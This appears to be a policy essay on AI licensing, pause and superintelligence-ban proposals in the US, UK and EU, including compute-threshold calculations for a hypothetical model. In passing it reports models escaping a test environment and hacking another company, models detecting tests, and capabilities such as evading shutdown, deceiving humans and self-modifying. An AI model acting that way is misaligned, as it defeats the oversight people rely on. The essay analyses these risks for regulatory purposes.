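The best-known call for AI licensing came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which would itself have needed a licence. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, he proposed an agency that would license AI above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. IBM's Christina Montgomery told the same hearing that Congress should regulate uses of AI instead, an approach closer to the EU's. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4.

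Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave licensing a theoretical basis in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that frontier models pose three problems for regulators: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and the capabilities spread quickly. The first makes it risky to wait for evidence of harm, and the other two make mistakes hard to correct. Anderljung and colleagues called for safety standards, reporting to regulators and a means of enforcement. Licensing was one option for enforcement, but they warned that it could reduce competition. Some of them worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which showed that strict rules had support inside the industry but also gave critics a reason to suspect self-interest.

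Later bills put more weight on evaluation. The U.S. Senate's *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* (2024), which Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced on 19 December 2024, lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in September 2025, would set up an evaluation programme under the Secretary of Energy. A developer that deployed a model above 10^26 FLOP without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the bill set no pass mark, so Heron's provider could submit the model, get a worrying result and release it anyway.

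The Senate draft that Stan reported in September 2026 would let the government block unsafe models. This power is stronger, but it amounts to a licence only if developers must wait for a decision.

Sanders first sought a licensing law by proposing a pause on construction. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in March, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress required federal approval of AI products before release. Besides this safety requirement, Congress would have to pass laws that prevent job losses, share the industry's wealth, protect electricity customers and the climate, and guarantee union jobs at new sites. Even after Congress met these conditions, the halt would continue until one of the laws expressly ended it.

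### The pause and charter in the Sanders-Casar bill

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026 would pause the development of advanced AI systems. Stan reports that the bill's official summary defines these as systems trained on at least 10^25 operations. The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

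The charter would license the company, but the bill also adds checks on each model. Developers would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Wilkins (2026) adds in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that developers would have to give the department's secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. The secretary could also change the definition of advanced AI as the technology develops.

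Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes an agency that would monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as getting around shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. A board of experts would give the agency independent scientific advice.

If Heron's provider were halfway through training when the bill became law, it would have to stop. Once the rules were ready, it would need a charter and an accepted plan to resume, and then approval to release the finished model. The department might first require the provider to remove some of Heron's hacking ability. If Heron turned out to help design biological weapons, it could also fall under the bill's permanent ban.

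The bill's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, the same as the EU's, but crossing it would stop development instead of adding duties. The pause would affect more than one or two leading companies. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold by June 2025.

Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it had little chance in the Republican Congress of the time (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The November elections improved its prospects somewhat. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Democrats to put a pause at the top of their agenda "on day one", but Wilkins notes that moderate Democrats may not support the bill.

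### Medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants

The United States has decades of experience with licensing dangerous products.

| Product | Time to approve | Cost | Failures after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New medicine | About 12 months for a standard review, 8 for a priority one, after years of trials | Application fee above $4 million; development around $1 billion, including failed drugs | About a third of new drugs later have a significant safety problem |
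| New type of aircraft | Typically 5 to 9 years | Mostly part of the development budget | Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people |
| Nuclear reactor | About 4 years for the licence to expand the Vogtle plant in Georgia | The company NuScale spent over $500 million preparing one design for approval | Partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 |

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, and found later safety problems with 71 of them. Companies withdrew only three, and most of the other cases led to new warnings. This is a respectable record, but it depends on doctors and companies continuing to report problems after approval, so an AI licence without that follow-up would be much less useful.

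The 737 MAX shows how an applicant can defeat a review. Boeing made a piece of flight-control software more powerful after FAA staff had evaluated it, and later admitted that its employees had misled the agency about the change. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's staff. An AI authority would face pressure to do the same, because the people who best understand a new model work for its developer.

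Nuclear licensing shows the opposite danger, which is excessive caution. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorised no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012. High building costs and weak demand explain much of this, but a regulator also has a reason to keep asking for more studies, because it is blamed for accidents and rarely for plants that are never built.

The comparison with AI is weakest on the standard an applicant has to meet. FAA guidance accepts a catastrophic failure condition only if its probability is around one in a billion per flight hour or less. The NRC uses a target of one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Engineers can estimate such figures from the known behaviour of parts, but nobody can do this for Heron. A regulator could run something like a drug trial, giving some novices access to Heron and others only the internet,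 but the participants would have to work with harmless substitutes for pathogens. Such a trial would also not measure the chance of losing control.

A medicine also stays the same after approval, whereas AI companies keep changing their models. At the rate of progress METR measured up to 2025, a model that spent 12 months in review would be far behind the frontier by its release, and the reviewers might have to start on its successor with outdated tests.

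The comparison fails in another way that favours stricter rules for AI. A patient usually takes a medicine for their own benefit and can ask about side effects, but the victims of a pathogen made with Heron's help would never have agreed to the risk.

### Objections to licensing and pausing AI

The most serious problem for licensing is the lack of an agreed safety test. Lorica asks who would set the criteria and decide that a model is safe enough. One reply is that the authority can begin with what it knows how to check, such as whether thieves could steal the weights. It can also approve weaker models because they lack the dangerous ability, which is easier to establish than whether safeguards are reliable. Neither approach resolves the case of Heron, where the tests are inconclusive. The authority would then have to use its judgement, perhaps by allowing access only to vetted users. This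 is a reason to require it to explain its decisions and to allow appeals. However, companies already make the same judgement about their own models, and they have money at stake.

Licensing could also protect large companies from competition, because they can afford lawyers, withstand long delays, and will know the regulators personally. Supporters reply that a high compute threshold exempts small companies, but this is less reassuring than it was in 2023. A training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million on Nvidia H100 chips, at $2 an hour per chip and 40% of peak speed. A start-up could raise that much, but it could not also pay for an approval process like NuScale's. The FDA waives the fee for a small company's first application, and an AI authority could do the same, or raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper.

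Developers who publish their weights would find a licence especially hard to get, because the authority would have to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards. It might allow Heron on the company's servers but forbid the open version, which would hurt researchers and small companies that need the weights. Delaying the open release might reduce this harm by giving software makers time to fix the weaknesses Heron can exploit, but it would do little about pathogens. For most open models, though, neither the cyber nor the biological danger is serious enough to justify requiring a licence.

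A pause has its own drawbacks. The think tank ITIF (2026) argued that the Sanders-Casar bill would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific research and lower prices for families. According to Roll Call, Casar also hopes for medical breakthroughs from AI, and he points out that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Researchers could still do a lot of useful work with existing tools and specialised models below the threshold. The loss would depend mainly on how long the pause lasts.

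*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, describes the pause as temporary, but the bill's conditions could take years to meet. Congress would have to fund the department, and the Senate would have to confirm its head. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010, went three years without a confirmed director because senators who disliked the agency blocked the vote. Rulemaking could also take years, since the 16 major federal rules that the US Government Accountability Office (2009) examined took about four years on average. It is unclear when a department counts as "fully staffed", and a president who wanted to prolong the pause could leave posts empty.

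The pause could also end too early. Its conditions concern the department and its rules, not the safety of AI, so an administration that wanted to restart development could hire quickly and adopt weak rules. The data centre bill quotes an appeal by scientists and technology leaders for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely, along with public support. That condition addresses safety more directly but is even harder to verify. The open letter of March 2023 called for a simpler measure, a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but companies did not stop.

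They carried on partly because no company or country wants to stop alone. The data centre bill cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. It also cites Anthropic's Dario Amodei as favouring an attempt to slow down on a similar condition. The Sanders-Casar pause would start without waiting for a joint agreement, though the bill directs the new department to pursue one on superintelligence.

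Congress could limit the uncertainty by ending the pause on a set date unless it votes for an extension. Companies and investors could then plan, and the department would have a deadline. But if the department missed it, advanced development would resume with no charter system in place.

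## Prohibition: how a ban on superintelligence would work

A prohibition has no conditions that a developer could meet to restart work. It lasts until a legislature repeals it, so the legal definition of the banned technology matters a great deal. The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill illustrates the difficulties. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it with help from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

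That summer, in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel argued that nobody, including the country that built it, could control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. He also cited an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. His bill would ban development as well as sales; a ban on sales alone would not prevent such accidents.

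### The draft and the bill before Parliament

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law, because they lack parliamentary time and government support. Stan reported that the bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on 13 November, a Friday. On Fridays, bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule usually come near the end of a long list. If time runs out before MPs reach a bill, a single objection stops it from going further that day. It is unclear what happened on 13 November, but the bill had not become law by early December.

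ControlAI published its draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, shortly before Sobel introduced the bill, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported. The text before MPs is probably close to this draft, because the definition of superintelligence that Pinsent Masons quotes differs from the draft's only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities". The offences and penalties may still differ. The draft also has mistakes that Parliament would need to correct. For example, its clause on fines for ignoring safety precautions refers to a subsection that creates no offence.

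### Superintelligence as a threat to the state

The draft defines superintelligence by its power, without comparing it to human intelligence. An AI system qualifies if it can seriously damage the UK's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain authorities: the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

This definition has the advantage of basing the ban on the danger a system poses. A model that outperformed people at most office work could remain legal if it posed no threat to the state, while a specialised hacking system could be illegal even if it was useless at everything else. The threshold would also depend on the state's defences, because a model that could cripple a badly protected government might do little harm to a well-protected one.

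The five verbs differ a lot in severity. A system would have to stop the police from working to "neutralise" them, but it might "circumvent" them just by attacking power stations in a way they could not trace. A court would have to decide how much of an authority's work a system must be able to defeat, and Parliament would be wise to settle this first.

### Resources, skills and accelerants

A superintelligence might be impossible to stop once it exists, so the draft also regulates "precursors", things that could lead to one. The Home Secretary would be in charge of these rules, which fits Sobel's view of superintelligence as a threat to national security.

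Precursor resources are measurable inputs, and the Home Secretary must count computing power for AI among them. The Home Secretary could require large suppliers to record who uses their chips or data centres, how much each customer uses and, if known, for what purpose. All suppliers would have to report customers they suspected of breaking the ban.

Precursor skills are abilities that suggest a model is getting closer to superintelligence. The Home Secretary must specify four of them in regulations:

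- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into doing serious harm
- obtaining money or other financial resources
- developing high-risk technology, such as biological weapons

A model has one of these skills only if it can use the skill "independently", while people do no more than give nominal approval or carry out the model's instructions. Because the rule depends on what the model is able to do, a company could not avoid it by having an employee approve each step of an attack that the model could carry out alone.

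Developers would have to take precautions against "material" improvements in these skills, meaning those an expert would see as a meaningful increase in the system's ability. The precautions would have to include filtering the training data and ensuring that training does not reward the skills. Developers would also have to manage other abilities that could carry over into a precursor skill, as programming can into hacking.

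Even this prohibition includes duties scaled to risk. The draft requires the burden on each developer to be proportionate to the risk that its work will materially improve a precursor skill. Heron's provider would have a lot more to do than the maker of a spam filter, who might have almost nothing to do. The Home Secretary would also have to explain to Parliament why the precautions went no further than the threats required, and review that explanation at least every six months. But these safeguards apply only to the precautions, not to the bans on deliberately improving a precursor skill and on automated AI research.

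The draft defines an "accelerant" as a goal that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible, and names only one, automated AI research. The ban covers work towards AI that carries out, with "material autonomy", a substantial part of AI research, including designing experiments, training models and developing specialised chips. An AI system has material autonomy if it determines or strongly influences the goals, designs or methods of the research without a person specifying or approving them before each important stage.

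This gives a fairly clear answer to Lorica's question about where a ban on self-improving AI would begin. An engineer who uses a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, and approves its design first, would be acting legally. A company that lets agents choose and run experiments all night without approval would probably be breaking the law. The approval requirement is weak because the draft does not require the person to understand what they approve. A manager who approved a hundred experiments an hour might therefore keep automated research legal, even though nominal human involvement does not count for precursor skills.

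### Offences and penalties

The draft makes it a crime to intentionally engage in activities designed to develop a superintelligence or to make its development easier. These include work designed to materially improve a precursor skill. It would be no defence that the work had benefits, followed a voluntary safety code or was part of research for another purpose.

A developer could also be guilty of recklessness without aiming at superintelligence. The prosecution would have to show that there was a substantial risk, and that the developer failed to consider it properly or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have stopped. Two rules make this easier to prove:

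- The court presumes a substantial risk if the work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill.
- Ignoring a relevant precaution is normally enough to establish recklessness, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

The maximum sentence for an individual is life in prison. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue could therefore be fined up to $1 billion, more than three times the maximum for most breaches of the AI Act. If the company carried on, the court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. The same penalties apply to automated AI research. A developer that only neglected the precautions would face a smaller range of consequences, and the Home Secretary would set the maximum fine.

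After a conviction for developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence, the court must confiscate the model's weights, training data, code and other relevant items, and normally order their destruction. This might deter a company more than a fine would, because the company would lose the model unless it had already published the weights.

Harsh penalties may lead a company to avoid tests that could incriminate it. To address this, the draft requires the Home Secretary to set up a self-reporting scheme within six months of the bill becoming law. The scheme would protect people who reported an accidental improvement, provided they had taken the required measures to avoid one. Whistleblowers who acted in good faith would also have protection. A company is unlikely to report a result that could send its directors to prison unless it is sure that the protection applies, so much would depend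 on the details.

### Would Heron be legal?

Suppose Heron's provider trained the model in London, and Heron was markedly better than its predecessor at finding and exploiting security flaws. Heron would probably not count as a superintelligence, because breaking into company networks takes far less capability than defeating the police or the army. But it can break in without help, so it has a precursor skill, and most experts would call the improvement material. Whether anyone committed a crime depends mainly on how the improvement came about.

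| How Heron was developed | Likely position under the draft |
|---|---|
| The provider set out to make it better at breaking into systems | A crime, even if the provider planned to sell it only to defenders |
| Hacking skill was a side effect of training in programming, and the provider took every required precaution | Probably legal, if the provider also acted on worrying test results |
| Hacking skill was a side effect, but the provider skipped a relevant precaution | Normally reckless, and the skipped precaution is an offence in itself |
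| AI agents chose and ran the training experiments without human approval | A crime, whether or not Heron became better at hacking |

The rule on deliberate improvement would seriously affect security companies. A company might train a model to break into banks' systems so that the banks could fix the weaknesses before criminals found them. The Hiroshima code accepts that developers can have good reasons to include hacking ability. Under the draft, training such a model could lead to a life sentence, because the benefits of the work are no defence.

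The side effect is probably the more common case and the harder one to judge. Heron's provider would start at a disadvantage because the court would presume a substantial risk. If it had filtered the data and tested the model during training, it would have a good defence. But if those tests showed Heron's hacking ability rising quickly and the provider continued training, the court would have to take that into account. The provider could therefore follow every written precaution and still not be sure it was acting legally.

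The rules on skills could not apply until the Home Secretary had specified the skills in regulations. The offences also cover only activities in the UK. If the provider trained Heron entirely in California, British customers could still use it, because the ban on deployment and operation covers only superintelligence. But the Home Secretary could order an operator to stop using Heron for up to six months at a time if its hacking ability posed a material risk to national security.

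### The American ban

The Sanders-Casar bill, introduced two weeks after Sobel's, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI. According to Stan, it defines superintelligence in two ways, as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and as a system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The sponsors' first definition was broader. The summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September covered any system whose abilities could "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of tasks. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that on the same day OpenAI released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the first definition might have banned a product already on sale, because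 it included systems that only match human abilities. Brockman does, however, have a commercial reason to describe OpenAI's model generously.

The bill also bans systems with any one of six "precursor characteristics", and this part could still reach current models. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, according to the libertarian magazine Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The characteristics include the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call adds a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions.

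Reason is hostile to the bill, but its main point is persuasive because it relies on the sponsors' own words. In their press release, Sanders and Casar said that today's models can already hack in this way and automate research to build smarter AI. If so, the bill would make some existing models illegal. A company might be able to keep its model by removing the trait under the new department's supervision, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a skill as closely tied to programming as hacking.

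| | UK draft | US bill |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of superintelligence | AI that can seriously damage national security by defeating the state's authorities | AI that beats people in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Ban on precursors | Deliberately or recklessly improving any of four skills; automating AI research | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six traits |
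| Existing models with dangerous skills | Stay legal unless they meet the definition of superintelligence | Illegal if they have a listed trait |
| Maximum prison sentence | Life | 20 years |
| Penalty for companies | £18 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is higher, and destruction of the model | "Corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution |

The US bill, like the UK draft, makes reckless violations a crime. Sanders's office compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. It also points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each said they would stop or delay development if their models became too dangerous to handle safely. On this view, the law would hold the companies to their own promises. But the companies kept the right to decide when a model is too dangerous, and the bill would take that right away.

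The American penalties are milder for individuals and potentially harsher for companies. Forced dissolution would punish thousands of employees and shareholders who had no say in the decision. Courts might therefore hesitate to order it, whereas they could set a fine to fit the offence.

Casar is also considering a smaller bill against recursive self-improvement. According to Reason, he said in an interview released on 11 November that this "skinny bill" would be an important priority in the new Congress and might win Republican support. The Sanders-Casar bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it. The British draft's definition of automated AI research would be a better starting point, provided that the people giving approval had to understand what they were approving.

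### The Statement on Superintelligence and campaigns elsewhere

Both bills followed the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025. Baroness Foster said in a House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026 that 800 prominent figures and more than 100,000 other people had signed the letter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). She said it called for a prohibition until there was both a scientific and a public consensus.

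Those conditions make the Statement's proposal closer to a very demanding pause. The British and American bills would ban superintelligence without such conditions, so even if researchers found a reliable way to control it, Parliament or Congress would still have to change the law. That requirement protects against premature claims that the problem is solved, but it could also keep a ban in place long after the reason for it had gone.

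The signatures are good evidence of concern but weak evidence of support for either bill, because the Statement contains no offences or penalties. Roll Call reports that the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an American campaign group, praised Sanders and Casar for confronting the problem but preferred "a more measured approach". A person can reasonably want both a ban on superintelligence and risk-based duties for less capable systems. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed the Statement and also helped lead the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice.

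ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, according to Pinsent Masons. Neither Canada nor Japan had adopted one by early December 2026.

### Could anyone prove it in time?

No safe test could fully prove that a model can defeat a country's armed forces. Testers can run simulations, but the results may not carry over to the real world, especially if the model detects that it is being tested. A prosecutor might have convincing proof only after the system had attacked, when the authorities could no longer enforce a verdict.

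Supporters answer that the law can act on precursors to superintelligence. Under the British draft, a prosecutor could charge a company with deliberately improving a model's hacking skills and would not have to show that a superintelligence existed. This is a good answer for the development offences, but it does not help with the separate ban on deployment and operation, for which the prosecutor would have to show that the system met the full definition.

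In the Lords debate, Lord Hunt argued that Britain could set a limit on superintelligence before the technology reached it, citing the 14-day limit on human embryo research as a precedent. Baroness Warnock's committee proposed that limit when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. The precedent supports setting a limit early, but it also suggests that the limit should be easy to measure, as a number of days is. Experts can disagree, for example, about whether a model's ability to manipulate people has increased in a "meaningful" way.

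Even supporters of a ban have not agreed on a definition of superintelligence. Before his bill, Sobel proposed an emergency power to shut down British data centres. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes superintelligence in that proposal as AI that can compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and upend international stability. The definition in his later bill might cover a system that cannot upend international stability. In the Lords, Lord Tarassenko preferred a five-level scale from Google DeepMind, on which a superintelligence outperforms all humans. In January 2026, about seven months before Brockman's remark about OpenAI's model, he placed general AI on the lowest level.

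These disagreements would do the most damage to a law that banned only superintelligence. They matter less under the British draft, because most prosecutions would probably concern precursors, but the breadth of the precursor rules therefore matters more.

### How much ordinary research would a ban reach?

Read literally, the British draft covers much ordinary commercial work. One precursor skill is the ability to run revenue-generating activity that can pay for services or infrastructure. An AI agent that managed an online shop by itself and used the income to pay for advertising would seem to have this skill. The rule on high-risk technology mentions vehicles and robots capable of causing physical harm, so it might cover a system that designs delivery vehicles. A start-up that deliberately made either system much better could be committing a crime.

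Supporters can point to several limits in the draft. It covers a skill only if the model can use it independently and experts could reasonably regard it as a sign that superintelligence is getting closer. The precautions must also be proportionate. In a speech quoted by Pinsent Masons, Sobel called AI "the crucial technology of the 21st century" and said that superintelligence was different, so he clearly does not want prison sentences for people who develop ordinary products such as AI shop assistants.

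His intentions would not bind a court, and the proportionality rule does not cover deliberate improvement. The start-up would have to rely mainly on a prosecutor's good sense, which is not enough protection when the maximum sentence is life in prison. Parliament could fix this by making deliberate improvement a crime only above a set level of skill. The draft already lets the Home Secretary set thresholds as evidence that an improvement is material, so this would be a small change. It would exempt the shop agent and still cover Heron, as long as testers could measure the skill reliably.

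### Would a ban give up too much?

Lord Patel, who said in the debate that he was deliberately taking a slightly different view, warned that people could lose new treatments and energy technologies. He argued that researchers need AI to learn quickly how proteins cause or prevent disease. He favoured regulation and cooperation with other countries over a moratorium.

Specialised systems can provide some of these benefits, which weakens his example. Lord Tarassenko noted that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, already outperforms any human at its one task. It cannot defeat the police or beat people at most tasks, so it would not count as a superintelligence under either bill. The precursor rules might still restrict a more autonomous successor if its ability to design medicines also helped it design toxins.

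A ban would sacrifice the most benefit if only a general superintelligence could make certain discoveries, or make them decades sooner. Supporters accept this loss because they think nobody could control such a system. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the American bill, as saying that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Their concern about control also helps explain why the British draft allows no defence based on benefits. Almost any developer could name a disease that its model might help to cure, so such a defence would make the ban largely ineffective.

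### Why the UK government refused

The September letter from more than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, also asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, according to Stan. The government would not support the bill but was considering narrower measures against national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

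In the January debate, a minister, Baroness Lloyd, defended regulating most AI according to how it is used, and said that Britain's security depended partly on being competitive in AI. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones argued in the same debate that this approach would fail for a superintelligence, because nobody could regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator. His objection is strong for superintelligence itself, but it does not show that a criminal ban would work better than compulsory testing of the models that come before superintelligence.

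When the government rejected the proposed kill switch, it argued more specifically that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available abroad or others developed it there, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. The same argument applies to Sobel's ban, since most leading developers are American, but it is not decisive, because Google DeepMind is based in London and would have to obey.

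Sobel accepts that his bill might not produce an international agreement by itself. The bill would require the Home Secretary to seek one and to hold or co-host a ministerial meeting every six months. The Conservative peer Lord Markham worried that a one-sided moratorium would help countries such as North Korea to get ahead. A ban on British companies would not stop North Korea, but it would harm Britain less than Lord Markham implies as long as American companies continued their work.

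In October the government proposed its own measure, a new clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Parliament accepts it, British officials could demand access to a model like Heron, whereas the AI Security Institute can now only request it. The clause would not make it a crime to train such a model.

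## How each regime decides that a model has become too capable

A law that applies only to the most capable models needs a way to identify them. Legislators have tried four: measuring the computation used in training, considering the company's size, testing what the model can do, and describing a dangerous model in words. The Hiroshima code uses none of these and leaves the choice to the developer.

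| Trigger | Where | Effect | When the developer can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations in training | AI Act | Duties on systemic risk | Before training |
| 10^25 operations in training | Sanders-Casar bill | Development stops until the pause ends | Before training |
| 10^26 operations in training | California and New York | Mainly disclosure duties | Before training |
| Revenue above $500 million | California | Most of the duties in SB 53 | From its yearly accounts |
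| Secret test of hacking ability | US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary early access for the government | After tests of the model |
| Definition of superintelligence in words | US and UK bills | Permanent ban | After training, if at all |

President Biden introduced a threshold of 10^26 operations into American policy in October 2023, when he ordered companies to report training runs above it. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but California still uses the same threshold.

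### How to count the operations

A short formula gives a good estimate for most language models:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network, mostly its weights) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

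Suppose that Heron's predecessor had 400 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That is slightly smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. The estimate is

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This model is well above the EU's compute threshold but well below California's. Its developer would have to assess systemic risks for the AI Office, but SB 53 would not treat it as a frontier model. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the developer would have had to stop. If Heron has twice as many parameters and twice as much training data, it takes four times the compute, or 1.4 × 10^26, which exceeds both thresholds.

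The European Commission's guidelines accept this formula and a second method, which multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The predecessor would take about 66 days to train on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed. The second method helps catch mistakes and lies, because when a company rents its chips, their owner also has records of their use.

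Under the guidelines, a provider should count all the compute that contributes to the model's abilities, including compute used to refine the model later and to generate private training data with another model, even if some samples were discarded. It can leave out safety tests and failed experiments. The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, so a provider could honestly report 9 × 10^24 for a model that took 1.1 × 10^25.

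Under the AI Act, whether a model is general-purpose depends on what it can do as well as on compute. The Commission uses a lower threshold of 10^23 operations as a sign that a model producing language, images or video is general-purpose, but a model that can only transcribe speech stays outside the rules even at 10^24. A pause based only on compute could stop a very large weather model.

### A filter or a verdict

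Heim and Koessler made the best-known case for this kind of trigger in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that compute is a rough indicator of a model's capabilities and risks, that a developer can calculate it early, and that outsiders can verify it. No other available measure had all these advantages. But they defended compute only as an initial filter to show regulators which models deserve a closer look. They thought tests and risk assessments should then determine what precautions the developer must take.

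Under the AI Act, a provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can try to avoid the extra duties by showing that the model is far less capable than the leading models. Much of the work the Act requires is finding out how dangerous the model is. According to the Commission's guidelines, good safeguards do not exempt a provider from the duties, because it still has to check that the safeguards work.

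In the Sanders-Casar bill, the same number determines whether work can continue at all. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer in Europe has to do some unnecessary testing and paperwork, while its developer in the United States would lose months or years. Heim and Koessler's argument doesn't support using the threshold to stop work. Someone who wants a pause could still defend a crude threshold by arguing that nobody has a better one and that delay is less harmful than disaster, but that argument is about the size of the danger and doesn't make compute a more accurate measure of it.

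Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, objected in 2024 even to the more modest use. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too quickly for a fixed compute threshold to work. Better data and training methods were letting small models outperform larger ones, and she thought regulators were overestimating how well anyone could predict which abilities would appear at which scale.

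Good evidence for her point about efficiency already existed. In 2022 DeepMind compared two of its models, Gopher and Chinchilla, trained with nearly the same amount of compute. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much training data. It scored 67.5% on a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, against 60% for Gopher.

DeepSeek's V3 model, which the Chinese company released in December 2024, is a more awkward case for the EU. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for its 14.8 trillion training tokens. That is a third of the EU's threshold, yet DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of the leading American models of the time. The AI Act's rules could still cover such a model because of its capabilities, but the automatic presumption would not apply.

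These cases show that compute is a poor way to rank models trained with similar amounts of it, but a much better one when the amounts differ widely. A model trained with 10^22 operations is very unlikely to rival one trained with 10^26 at about the same time, and a filter mostly has to separate models that far apart.

### What the count leaves out

Since Hooker wrote, developers have put much more effort into models that reason at length before they answer. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, or 1.6 × 10^12 for Heron. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 8 × 10^14 operations. If Heron first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 200 times as many operations and may answer a hard problem much better, but its training compute is the same. A customer who pays for more reasoning can thus get a more capable Heron than the threshold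 was meant to describe.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, creates a different gap because the Commission's guidelines let the developer leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Suppose Heron's provider trains a small copy with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^24 operations. If Heron generated a tenth of those tokens, that adds 1.6 × 10^24 operations, and the copy stays below the EU's line. If Heron generated half of them and the provider kept them private, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the copy is above the line. The rule on synthetic data narrows the gap, but a company can stay below the line by using less synthetic data.

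Further training by the original provider counts, because the European Commission treats all later versions as the same model. The rule is much looser for other companies, which take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the original compute. For Heron, a third is 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so another company could use more than four times the EU's threshold to improve Heron's hacking skills without taking on those duties. The one-third rule makes sense for the many small firms that adapt a model to their own business, but it allows far too much for a model as large as Heron. A fixed upper limit alongside the fraction would solve the problem.

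### How quickly the line goes out of date

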